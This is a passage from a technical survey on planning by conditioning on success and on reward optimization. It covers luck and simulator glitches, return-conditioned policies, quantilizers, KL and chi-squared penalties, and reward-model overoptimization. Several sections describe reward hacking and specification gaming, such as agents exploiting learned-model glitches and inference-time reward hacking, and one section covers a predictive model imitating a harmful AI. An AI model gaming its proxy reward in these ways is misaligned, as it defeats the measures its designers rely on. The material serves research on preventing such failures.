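A program that makes no prediction about a feature gives all of that feature's values equal probability, so it has no effect on the result for that feature. Multiplying programs is easy because the model treats each feature of each object separately, so each normalization covers only a short list of values.

The weights θ matter because two programs may describe the same regularity. If each gives the player's death a probability of 0.9, multiplying and renormalizing gives 0.99, as if the programs were independent evidence. Giving each program a weight of ½ restores 0.9. Piriyakulkij and colleagues fit the weights to observed play and remove programs whose weights are very low.

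Their agent collected the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are rare, after a demonstration of less than a minute and at most 3,000 further steps. It also collected the key in a rearranged version of the game without a new demonstration. PPO didn't get the key in either version after 20 million steps. In Pong, the new agent lost by about 12 points, while PPO won by 17 after its longer training. The method needs a list of objects instead of raw pixels, and the researchers had to adapt the object detector by hand, so they tested only these two games and their variants.

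In Montezuma's Revenge, Piriyakulkij and colleagues also added hard conditions that rule out physically impossible scenes. Planning then succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts, up from 2 without the conditions, and in 4 of 9 in the rearranged version, also up from 2. With so few attempts, these differences could be due to chance. Next-step predictions were hardly more accurate with the conditions (31%) than without them (30%). The researchers suggest that the conditions keep wrong predictions plausible enough for the planner to continue from them.

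## Conditioning on rare success: selection for luck and for model errors

A planner that conditions a simulator on success keeps some runs because their actions were good. It also keeps runs in which the environment happened to respond well, and runs in which the simulator predicted something that wouldn't happen in the real world. As genuine success becomes rarer, luck and model errors can account for more of the kept runs. With a correct simulator, a planner can estimate how often luck occurs and average over it, as Levine's correction does. Averaging doesn't remove a model error, because the simulator makes the same mistake every time.

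### Policies that predict actions from a desired return

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recorded runs. Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this by training a neural network to predict each action from the earlier part of the run and the return that followed. The user then specifies a high return, and the network produces the actions that usually preceded such a return in the data.

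Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data the network would learn:

π(a | s, return = g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β is the policy that collected the data and g is the requested return. The calculation is the same as the traveller's, except that it conditions on a return instead of on arriving on time. Like the log E[exp V] backup, it is optimistic because it counts lucky runs as examples of how to succeed.

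*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that more data doesn't help, using a choice among three actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second is a gamble that gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third is a worse gamble that averages −5 and never gives exactly 1.

Suppose the data contain 100 runs of each action. All 100 safe runs and 50 runs of the better gamble end with a return of 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 gambles a third of the time. Its average return is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17. The proportions would be the same with 300 million runs.

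### Rare returns need more data and less randomness

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a policy can fall short of the return it is asked for:

requested return − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here H is the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, ε is the largest probability at any step that the environment departs from its usual response, and α is the share of recorded runs that reach the requested return. With 10 steps and an ε of 0.001, the shortfall is at most 1.2 if 10% of the runs reach the requested return. If only 0.1% do, the upper bound rises to about 100, which guarantees nothing because no run can have a return above 10.

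In a deterministic environment with unlimited data, requesting the best achievable return leads to the optimal policy. But this can require an enormous amount of data. In one example from the paper, a good first action stands out only among runs with very high returns, and learning to prefer it takes about 10^(H/2) runs, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is 10 billion runs.

Value-based methods need far less data here because they learn about individual steps and can join the good parts of different runs, which return-conditioned policies generally can't do. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested both on a simulated point moving in a plane, with a reward of 1 in a central region and −1 in a ring around it. Very few of the recorded runs had a positive total reward, and the return-conditioned policies never learned to earn one. Value-based methods also did better on most of the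 standard datasets in the study. But return-conditioned policies did well on a pen-handling task with only 25 recorded runs, where a simple value-based method was unstable.

*Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that performance follows the requested return up to about the highest return in the dataset, but drops sharply when the requested return is higher.

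### Conditioning only on what actions control

Paster and colleagues prove exactly when a policy of this kind can reliably reach a target. Learning that a run hit the target must not change the probabilities of the environment's responses:

P(next state | history, target reached) = P(next state | history)

The history includes the agent's latest action. A return of 1 fails this test in the gambling example because it reveals that the gamble paid off.

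Their method, ESPER, gives each recorded run a label that passes the test. One network assigns the labels, and a second uses them to predict the environment's next state. The first network learns to make its labels useless for that prediction but informative about the agent's actions. In the gambling example, the label may therefore reveal which action the agent took, but not whether it paid off. ESPER then averages the returns of all runs with the same label and trains a policy to choose actions given a requested average. Only the safe action has an average return of 1, so the policy always takes it when the requested average is 1.

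The table compares ESPER with Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning, a value-based method. The highest possible average is 1 in each task:

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against an erratic opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile game | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four comparison is uncertain because the paper's text reports an average of at most 0.2 for Decision Transformer. In the game 2048, increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million frames made no difference to Decision Transformer, as the theory predicts. Paster and colleagues note that ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment and that its training is sensitive to settings.

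Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that two very different behaviours can have the same average return, so a policy that conditions on the average may blend them. Their method conditions on a learned summary z of the future instead. The summary must carry no information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and the latest action already provide:

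I(reward; z | history, action) = 0 and I(next state; z | history, action) = 0

I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. At deployment, the program draws many values of z, predicts the average return for each and uses the one with the highest prediction. In the paper's example, one action gives a return of 100 with probability 0.01 and another always gives 10. Conditioning on the highest recorded return selects the first action, even though its average return is only 1. The new method compares averages and selects the second.

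Yang and colleagues prove that each predicted return equals the return the policy gets, provided the data match the environment and learning is perfect. In a slippery grid world, their method did about as well as Decision Transformer when the data came from a fairly good policy, and outperformed it by more as that policy got worse. The constraint removes selection for luck, but when learning is imperfect, choosing the z with the highest predicted return still favours predictions that are too high.

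### What one exact step guarantees

Russo gives a more favourable account of conditioning on success. If the designer cares only about the probability of success and conditions on success itself, one step of conditioning can't lower that probability. The step multiplies each action's probability by Q(s, a)/V(s), as in expectation-maximization. The average success rate of the new choices in a state is therefore E[Q²]/E[Q], which is never less than the old average, E[Q].

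Russo measures how far the step may move the policy by the χ² (chi-squared) divergence from the old one:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ (π(a) − π₀(a))² / π₀(a)

Dividing by π₀(a) strongly limits how much the new policy can raise the probability of a rare action. If an action starts at 0.01% and the limit is 0.1, the new policy can take it at most 0.33% of the time. A KL limit of the same size would allow about 2.3%.

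The success rates determine the limit, so no designer chooses it. It equals the variance of the success rates divided by the square of their mean, averaged over the states in successful runs, which is the same ratio that gave the traveller's relative gain. For Russo's two slot machines, with payout rates of 0.495 and 0.505, the divergence is 2 × 0.005²/0.5 = 0.0001, which is also the relative gain. The step does no harm, but it closes only 1% of the gap to always playing the better machine.

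This guarantee is consistent with an example that Brandfonbrener and colleagues present as a failure. A good machine pays out 90% of the time and a bad one 10%, but the recorded policy picks the good one on only 10 of every 100 pulls. Each machine then produces 9 payouts, so conditioning on a payout gives a policy that picks each machine half the time. The new policy succeeds 50% of the time, which is below the 90% possible by always picking the good machine but above the recorded policy's 18%.

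### Return thresholds and lucky states

The guarantee applies to the event being conditioned on, which may not be what the designer wants. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, while another returns 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A policy that picks each action half the time has an average return of 0.5. Conditioning this policy on a return of 1 produces one that always picks the second action. This doubles the probability of a return of 1, from 5% to 10%, but lowers the average return from 0.5 to 0.1.

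Russo avoids the mismatch by using a biased coin toss to decide whether each run counts as a success. A run with a return of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1, counts as a success with probability 0.7, so the overall probability of success equals the expected return. Practitioners more often count every run with a return above a threshold as a success, which can work better or worse than the coin toss.

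Russo illustrates both outcomes with 100 slot machines. One has an average payout of 0.9 and rarely strays far from it. The other 99 average 0.5 but mostly pay close to 0 or close to 1. The table treats those 99 as identical, with a typical spread, and starts from a policy that picks every machine equally often:

| Definition of success | Good machine succeeds | Each volatile machine succeeds | Good machine's share afterwards | Average payout afterwards |
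|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conditioning | – | – | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Biased coin | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payout above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payout above 0.99 | 1.5% | 6.4% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 separates the machines better than the coin does. At 0.99, success requires a lucky outcome, which the volatile machines produce more often, so conditioning on success makes the policy worse than it was before conditioning.

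Luck also affects which states appear in the training data. Suppose a gate is open on 10% of days, and runs succeed 90% of the time when it is open and 0.1% of the time when it is closed. The gate was open in about 99% of the successful runs. A policy trained on those runs will face a closed gate on 90% of days, although only about 1% of its training data comes from such days.

With exact conditioning this doesn't matter, because the policy has the right probabilities in every state. A trained network has errors, and Russo bounds their effect on the success rate by √(M × Δ/2), where Δ is the network's excess prediction error on successful runs. In his proof, M is the largest ratio of how often the new policy visits a state to how often the successful runs did. The main text of the paper inverts this ratio. In the gate example M is about 91, so a small training error can come with a large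 drop in the success rate. In a deterministic environment, such as text generation, M is 1.

### A glitch in the simulator

Suppose a driving simulator has a glitch that lets a car pass through a wall and reach its goal. This happens in one run in 1,000 from the prior, and it never coincides with a genuine success. The glitch's share of the successful runs is:

P(glitch | success) = 0.001 / (0.001 + P(genuine success))

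| Probability of genuine success | Share of successes due to the glitch |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 91% |
| 0.00001 | 99% |

The simulator is equally accurate in every row. The glitch is negligible when the task is easy, but it accounts for nearly all the apparent solutions when the task is difficult.

How much harm this does depends on what causes the glitch. If it occurs at random, regardless of what the driver does, the runs it adds contain ordinary driving. If genuine success has probability 0.0001, then about 91% of the time a planner that samples from the posterior would act as it did before conditioning. If a particular manoeuvre triggers the glitch, the planner performs that manoeuvre 91% of the time and hits the wall in the real world.

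Levine's correction helps when the glitch is random, because it compares how often each action succeeds, and a random glitch raises every action's success rate equally. Rerunning a plan in the simulator helps detect luck, since a plan that succeeded by luck will usually fail when repeated. Neither method helps when a manoeuvre reliably triggers the glitch, because the manoeuvre will succeed in the simulator every time.

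The χ² limit doesn't protect against the glitch either, because it grows with the differences in apparent success. Suppose the manoeuvre has a prior probability of 0.001 and always works in the simulator, while all other actions share one genuine success rate. If that rate is 0.1, the limit is about 0.08. If it is 0.0001, the limit is about 826, which allows the manoeuvre's probability to rise to 91%. Russo's guarantee still holds inside the simulator, where success rises from 0.11% to 91%, but on a real road success falls from 0.01% to 0.001%.

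Approaching a difficult target through repeated mild conditions doesn't avoid the problem. If genuine success has a probability of 0.1, the manoeuvre's probability rises to 1%, 9%, 50% and then 91% over four rounds. Together, the four rounds have the same effect as one condition with a probability of 0.0001, the chance of four genuine successes in a row. If each round used real runs instead of simulated ones, the manoeuvre would fail and disappear from the data.

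### Planners in learned world models

Learned world models have many such errors, especially in situations that their training data rarely cover. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. In early attempts, the agent found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, and it could make a fireball disappear as it formed.

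Ha and Schmidhuber reduced this exploitation by making the model's predictions more random. The table shows how many time steps the agent survived, out of a maximum of 2,100:

| Randomness setting of the model | Survival in the model | Survival in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play survived for about 210 steps, so at the lowest setting, an agent with an almost perfect score in the model did no better than chance in the game. Adding randomness made the model's errors harder to exploit, but too much made the model too noisy to learn from. This agent maximized a score instead of conditioning on success, but both methods favour runs that end well in the model.

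Diffusion planners are more directly related to conditioning. They use a diffusion model to generate all the states and actions of a plan together. Michael Janner and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 and used control as inference to derive a way to guide each denoising step with estimates of the plan's return. Because the planner generates the states as well as the actions, guidance can produce a sequence of states that the actions wouldn't cause.

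In 2025, Kyowoon Lee and Jaesik Choi attributed infeasible plans mainly to inaccurate guidance, which moves a plan away from the training data. They correct this by moving each partly denoised plan back towards similar recorded ones. The same year, Haofei Lu and colleagues studied more than 6,000 diffusion models and found that generating plans without guidance and choosing the one with the highest estimated value could work better than guiding the generation.

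One possible reason is that choosing from a limited number of plans limits how much selection can raise any plan's probability. If one plan in 1,000 exploits a glitch, the best of 50 plans will exploit it at most 5% of the time, however high its estimated value. Conditioning on success when the genuine probability of success is 0.0001 raises the same plan's probability to 91%. However, the study compared overall performance, so it doesn't show that fewer model errors explain the difference.

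### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A sequence model can also mislead an agent about facts that were settled before the agent acted. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is, so in the data the box the expert opens always contains the prize.

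An agent that doesn't know where the prize is, but copies the expert, picks each box half the time. If it then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the chosen box contains the prize, although the real probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Their second example shows how the mistake can resist correction. There are five slot machines, and an expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. Suppose the agent plays machine 3 and gets nothing:

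- If the agent treats its choice as the expert's, the choice multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, against any one other machine, by 6. The failure multiplies them by 1/3. The agent's belief in machine 3 therefore rises from 20% to 33%, even though the machine has just failed.
- If the agent treats its choice as its own, only the failure counts, and the belief falls to 8%.

The second calculation treats the action as an intervention, which the agent set without knowing the facts that guided the expert. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs for each calculation. The agent settled on a wrong machine in two of the runs with the first calculation, and found the best machine in all three with the second.

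The same problem affects a policy that conditions on a goal. The agent chooses the goal itself, so the choice gives it no information about the hidden state of the world. In the recorded data, however, successful runs may come mostly from situations where the expert knew success was easy. Russo's guarantee doesn't apply, because it assumes that the old policy acted on the same information as the new one. The expert with the boxes succeeds every time, but a copy without the expert's information succeeds half the time.

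Ortega and colleagues' method can prevent self-delusion during training if an expert shows what they would have done in each situation the agent reaches. They describe preventing it with recordings alone as an open problem. Self-delusion has little effect when the agent's observations already reveal what the expert knew.

### Improbable observations in predictive models

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a very capable language model as a predictor of the data it might be shown. A user can condition the model on an observation, such as a web page or a camera image, but not directly on a fact about the world. The model then infers which hidden circumstances would most probably have produced that observation.

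Conditioning on an improbable observation may lead to an explanation that the user didn't intend. In one of the paper's examples, the user conditions on Evan Hubinger moving away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he is going home to his family. A better-informed model, with data showing that he grew up there, might instead infer an earthquake, because even a good predictor can't anticipate one.

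A user might condition on a camera showing a diamond in its vault. The diamond may be there, or a thief may have taken it and put a screen in front of the camera. If a screen is ten times as probable as an intact diamond under this condition, the model should predict a screen 91% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as for the driving glitch, but here the model correctly predicts how the observation would come about. The problem is that the observation is a poor test of what the user wants.

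Hubinger and colleagues worry most about conditions that lead a model to predict the output of another AI system. If a user asks for work far beyond what people usually produce, the most probable author may be an AI, and the model would then imitate that system, including any harmful aims. More ambitious requests are less probable conditions and carry more of this risk. The researchers still regard careful conditioning as the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from such models. They consider using the models to choose actions in the world a separate and more dangerous use.

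### Reducing model errors

Conditioning only on what actions control is the right remedy for luck, but it does not remove model errors that an action triggers. Planners can use three other safeguards against these errors.

An ensemble is a group of models trained separately so that their errors may differ. Suppose genuine success has probability 0.0001 and occurs in both of two models, while the driving glitch has probability 0.001 in the first model and the second shares it with probability 0.1. Requiring success in both models cuts the glitch's expected probability to 0.0001 and its share of the successes from 91% to about 50%. The second model does not help if the models share the glitch because the same situation is missing from all their data. In 2018, Thanard Kurutach and colleagues found that policies exploited a single learned model where data were scarce, and that training on an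 ensemble reduced the problem.

A milder target makes genuine success more common. Keeping the glitch's share below 5% requires genuine success to be at least 19 times as probable as the glitch, or about 2% here. But the designer usually doesn't know the glitch's probability, and choosing a milder target gives up some performance.

Checking plans outside the model is the most direct safeguard. The glitch appears about once in 1,000 ordinary runs, but 91% of plans selected for a rare success rely on it, so a single trial will probably expose it. The trial has to be safe, which may mean driving slowly towards a foam wall or using a simulator that someone else built.

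The results can then improve the model. In late 2025, Arjun Parthasarathy and colleagues ran plans from learned world models in an accurate simulator and retrained the models on the outcomes. They also tried training on inputs chosen to make the models' errors large. With these methods, a planner matched or beat a search that took ten times as long. But removing one glitch may leave others. If a task has a genuine success probability of 0.0001, the remaining glitches together must occur in fewer than about one run in 190,000 to account for less than 5% of the successes.

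## Whether inference reduces exploitation of a flawed objective

Even a planner with a perfect simulator can choose bad outputs if its score is wrong. Designers usually can't write down everything they want, so they use a proxy reward r that only approximates what they want. A planner can maximize the proxy, reweight a reference policy by exp(r/α), or condition the reference policy on a proxy score above some threshold. When the proxy scores a bad output far too high, these methods can differ greatly in how likely they are to produce it.

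### How much each method can amplify a rare output

Let P(x) be the probability of output x under the reference policy, and let E be the event that an output passes the test. Bayes' rule gives:

P(x | E) = P(x) × P(E | x) / P(E) ≤ P(x) / P(E)

The inequality holds because P(E | x) can't exceed 1. If one output in 100 passes the test, conditioning makes no output more than 100 times as probable. The same limit applies to any set of outputs, so it also limits exploitation of flaws that the designer didn't anticipate, as long as the reference policy rarely produces outputs that exploit them.

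Reweighting multiplies the probability of x by exp(r(x)/α)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/α) under the reference policy. If every score lies between a and b, this factor is at most exp((b − a)/α). No single limit holds for all reward functions, because a high enough score can bring the probability of x arbitrarily close to 1.

Suppose ordinary outputs all score 5, and one output in 100,000 has a flaw that earns it a score of 20. At a temperature of 1, the odds of the flawed output are 0.00001 × exp(15), or about 33 to 1. The second column of results shows what happens if the flaw earns 30 instead:

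| Method | Flawed output scores 20 | Flawed output scores 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Maximizing | 100% | 100% |
| Reweighting, α = 3 | 0.15% | 4% |
| Reweighting, α = 2 | 1.8% | 73% |
| Reweighting, α = 1 | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Condition: at least 5 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Condition: at least 10 | 100% | 100% |

Control as inference also conditions on an event, the optimality variable, so the limit of 1/P(E) applies there too. But the designer has to subtract the highest score from every score to keep the probabilities from exceeding 1. A single output with a score of 20 then reduces every ordinary output's chance of passing to exp(−15), which raises the limit to about 97,000. With a fixed threshold, one mistaken score can't change whether the other outputs pass.

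The condition "at least 5" is safe but useless, because every output passes. The condition "at least 10" accepts only the flawed output, so P(E) is one in 100,000 and the limit allows complete exploitation. In practice ordinary scores vary, and a threshold that accepts the top 1% can improve the typical output while keeping the probability of the flawed one below 0.1%. Repeating the selection weakens this protection, as it did with the driving glitch. Five rounds that each accept the top 10% can make an output 100,000 times as probable.

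### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a decision rule on this limit. An agent that follows the rule is called a quantilizer. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), it ranks actions by expected utility and chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as how often people take each action.

If hidden costs are never negative, the limit on probabilities becomes a limit on cost:

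average cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the base distribution

If people cause an average of €100 of hidden damage per task, a quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of their actions causes an average of at most €1,000. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee has higher expected utility. But the guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one human action in 100,000 causes a €1 billion crash, the average damage is €10,000 per task, and drawing from the top 1% could raise it to €1 million.

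MIRI notes that quantilizing may also limit delegation to maximizers. An agent that accepts any good enough action might build a maximizer to do the job. The probability that a quantilizer takes that action is at most 1/q times the action's probability under the base distribution, so it will rarely delegate this way if people rarely do.

Drawing from the top 10% of actions at each step is riskier in long tasks. Over ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions 10 billion times as probable. An agent can avoid this by ranking whole policies or sequences instead of single actions, but there are far more of them to rank. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

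Carey's *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019) examines what happens when the proxy omits benefits as well as costs. Suppose half of the demonstrated actions bring an omitted benefit of 100 and the other half an omitted harm of 100. The demonstrations are harmless on average, but if the proxy ranks the harmful half higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 causes a harm of 100 every time. Without a limit on the omitted benefits, quantilizing has no performance guarantee, while imitating all the demonstrations still has one.

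Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent trained to maximize it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximizer in all three tasks. In the hopping task, imitating the top 1% of runs also worked clearly better than imitating all of them. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitating all runs. One of these was the pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on limited samples, so they only approximated the policies in the theorem.

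### Training language models as inference

Developers often fine-tune a language model to maximize a learned reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a prior. Let π₀ be the original model, π the fine-tuned one, and α × KL(π ‖ π₀) the penalty. As in the optimality-variable model, the best π is the posterior π*, which is proportional to π₀ × exp(r/α). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof.

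This interpretation explains why a model can lose its variety when developers leave out the penalty. Maximizing expected reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues also use the interpretation to separate two kinds of failure. The target distribution may not describe what people want, or the trained model may not match the target. The same target can apply to fine-tuning and to methods that filter a model's outputs without retraining it.

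Treating reward as evidence doesn't make it reliable. In the earlier example, a score 15 points too high counts as 3.3-million-to-one evidence for the flawed output. The formula has no term for the chance that the score is wrong. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reward models are imperfect proxies and that their account offers little help in choosing settings such as the size of the penalty.

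### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the effect of a KL penalty depends on how often very large scoring errors occur. The proxy is U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

Suppose the probability that the proxy score exceeds t is 1/t³, for any t above 1, and that errors cause the extreme scores. A policy can raise the average score by 15 while staying extremely close to the reference policy:

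| Scores to make more common | New probability of these scores | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 |
| Above 100,000 | 0.01% | 15 | 0.002 |
| Above 10 million | 0.0001% | 15 | 0.00003 |

In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy 999,999 times in a million, so its true utility hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the proxy is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy score and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. With a heavy-tailed proxy, the average of exp(r/α) is infinite at every temperature, so the reweighted posterior doesn't exist.

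Conditioning on a score threshold has a similar problem. If the errors are independent of utility and have a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually brings average utility back to its original level. If these independent errors instead have a sufficiently light tail, and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without limit.

Rare large errors can have much the same effect as a heavy tail. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one output in 100,000, regardless of its quality, gets 10 extra points by mistake:

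| Threshold | Outputs that pass | Share of these with the error | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.04% | 2.37 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.7% | 3.26 |
| 4 | 0.004% | 24% | 3.21 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 97% | 0.14 |

A moderately strict threshold works well, but a very strict one selects almost only outputs with errors. Exponential reweighting behaves differently because exp((V + X)/α) = exp(V/α) × exp(X/α), so it raises the average quality V to 1/α whatever the errors X are. At a temperature α of 0.2, almost every output has the error, but the average quality is still 5 because reweighting also favors the best outputs among those with the error.

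This benefit depends on the errors being independent of true quality. If the flaw reduced an output's true quality to 0, the average quality at a temperature of 0.2 would be almost exactly 0. Kwa and colleagues show that even errors that average zero at every level of quality can be harmful. In their example, only mediocre outputs have random errors, so the outputs with the highest scores are mediocre.

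Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models for signs of heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random texts in one test and 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat in another. The results mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores but found none that would make the low-KL strategy worthwhile. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search couldn't rule out more extreme texts. They conclude that KL penalties alone don't explain why this kind of training works.

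### Measuring overoptimization

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how far a model can optimize a proxy before quality drops. A large reward model stood in for human judgment, and they trained smaller reward models on its preferences to serve as proxies. As they optimized a language model against a proxy, the larger model's score typically rose at first and then fell, although the proxy's score kept rising. They fitted these curves to the true score, writing d for the square root of the KL divergence:

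Best of n: d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies allowed more improvement before the decline. An explicit KL penalty gave a higher proxy score at the same divergence but no measurable gain in the true score. Hubinger and colleagues note of this result that, in practice, a penalty is often little more effective than stopping training at a chosen divergence.

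Kwa and colleagues suggest that this decline can occur with light-tailed rewards because the reward's errors depend on utility. Features that earn a text unusually high scores may also make it worse.

Exploitation can happen without any training. "Best of n" sampling generates n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score, which makes any output at most n times as probable as in a single draw. In the bell-curve example, the average true quality is 2.5 with 100 candidates and 3.5 with 10,000, but it drops to 1.8 with 100,000 because at least one candidate then usually has the error.

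*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which stronger selection must eventually reduce true reward. It proposes drawing the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution, which very closely approximates exponential reweighting without computing Z if rewards are uniformly distributed. A second algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the amount of selection that maximizes true reward. In their experiments, such hedging significantly outperformed standard best-of-n with little extra computation. Finding that amount requires some information about true quality, so hedging can't compensate for errors that nobody has measured.

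### Limiting χ² divergence instead of KL

The choice of limit matters most for rare outputs. A policy that draws from the top 1% makes no output more than 100 times as probable, and has a χ² divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6. The table shows how probable an output that starts at one in 100,000 could become under each limit alone:

| Limit on the policy | Highest possible probability of the rare output |
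|---|---|
| No output more than 100 times as probable | 0.1% |
| χ² divergence of at most 99 | 3.1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 46% |

The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more probable an output becomes, while the χ² penalty grows with the ratio itself. In Russo's analysis of success conditioning, the success rates determine the χ² limit, so it can become very loose. In *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024), the designer instead chooses the strength of the penalty.

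They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. They then prove that, for any policy that visits only these states and actions:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. With a χ² divergence of 1, the true reward rises by at least half a standard deviation. With a divergence of 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

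The designer has to estimate r, and a small sample may miss a rare flaw that lowers r. The χ² divergence here compares the states the policies reach as well as the actions they take. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step eventually caused dangerous glucose levels. A penalty based only on its actions would miss most of this change.

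Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. The proxies included average car speed instead of commuting time, and insulin cost instead of patient health. Their table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
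| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions only | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| χ², states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented most of the damage caused by optimizing the proxy without one. Penalizing states as well as actions made a large difference for glucose control, where penalties on actions alone gave no improvement over the reference policy. Switching from KL to χ² usually helped less than including states. For the language model, the difference of 0.13 between KL and χ² was smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL training runs.

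Each result uses the penalty strength that worked best for that method. A designer who can't observe true reward may not find the same setting, although χ² penalties also worked over a wider range of settings.

### Collapse despite a penalty

A KL penalty doesn't necessarily preserve variety. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, trace the problem to the target distribution. For two outputs x and y, the posterior gives:

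π*(x) / π*(y) = [π₀(x) / π₀(y)] × exp((r(x) − r(y)) / α)

If two correct answers have equal reward, their relative probabilities don't change, so an answer that the original model wrote 1,000 times as often as the other stays 1,000 times as common at any temperature. If the rewards differ by 0.1 and the temperature is 0.01, the better answer's odds over the other increase by a factor of about 22,000. A perfectly trained model can therefore produce answers with little variety.

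Other researchers use "collapse" in a weaker sense. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every output that starts with nonzero probability keeps nonzero probability. In the first example, the ordinary outputs keep some probability, but only 3% in total. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse, which comes from maximizing expected reward.

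Reversing the penalty can make exploitation worse. The usual penalty is KL(π ‖ π₀), known as reverse KL. Forward KL swaps the two distributions, and people often favor it because it heavily penalizes a policy for abandoning any common output. But it averages over the reference policy's outputs, so raising the probability of a very rare output costs almost nothing. With the flawed output at one in 100,000 and a temperature of 1, the exact solutions are:

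| Flawed output's lead in score | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.15% | 80% |
| 15 | 97% | 93% |

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) shows that, in general, forward KL limits the combined probability of all strategies except the best one to at most α divided by the best strategy's lead in reward. With α = 1 and a lead of 15, their combined probability is at most 6.7%.

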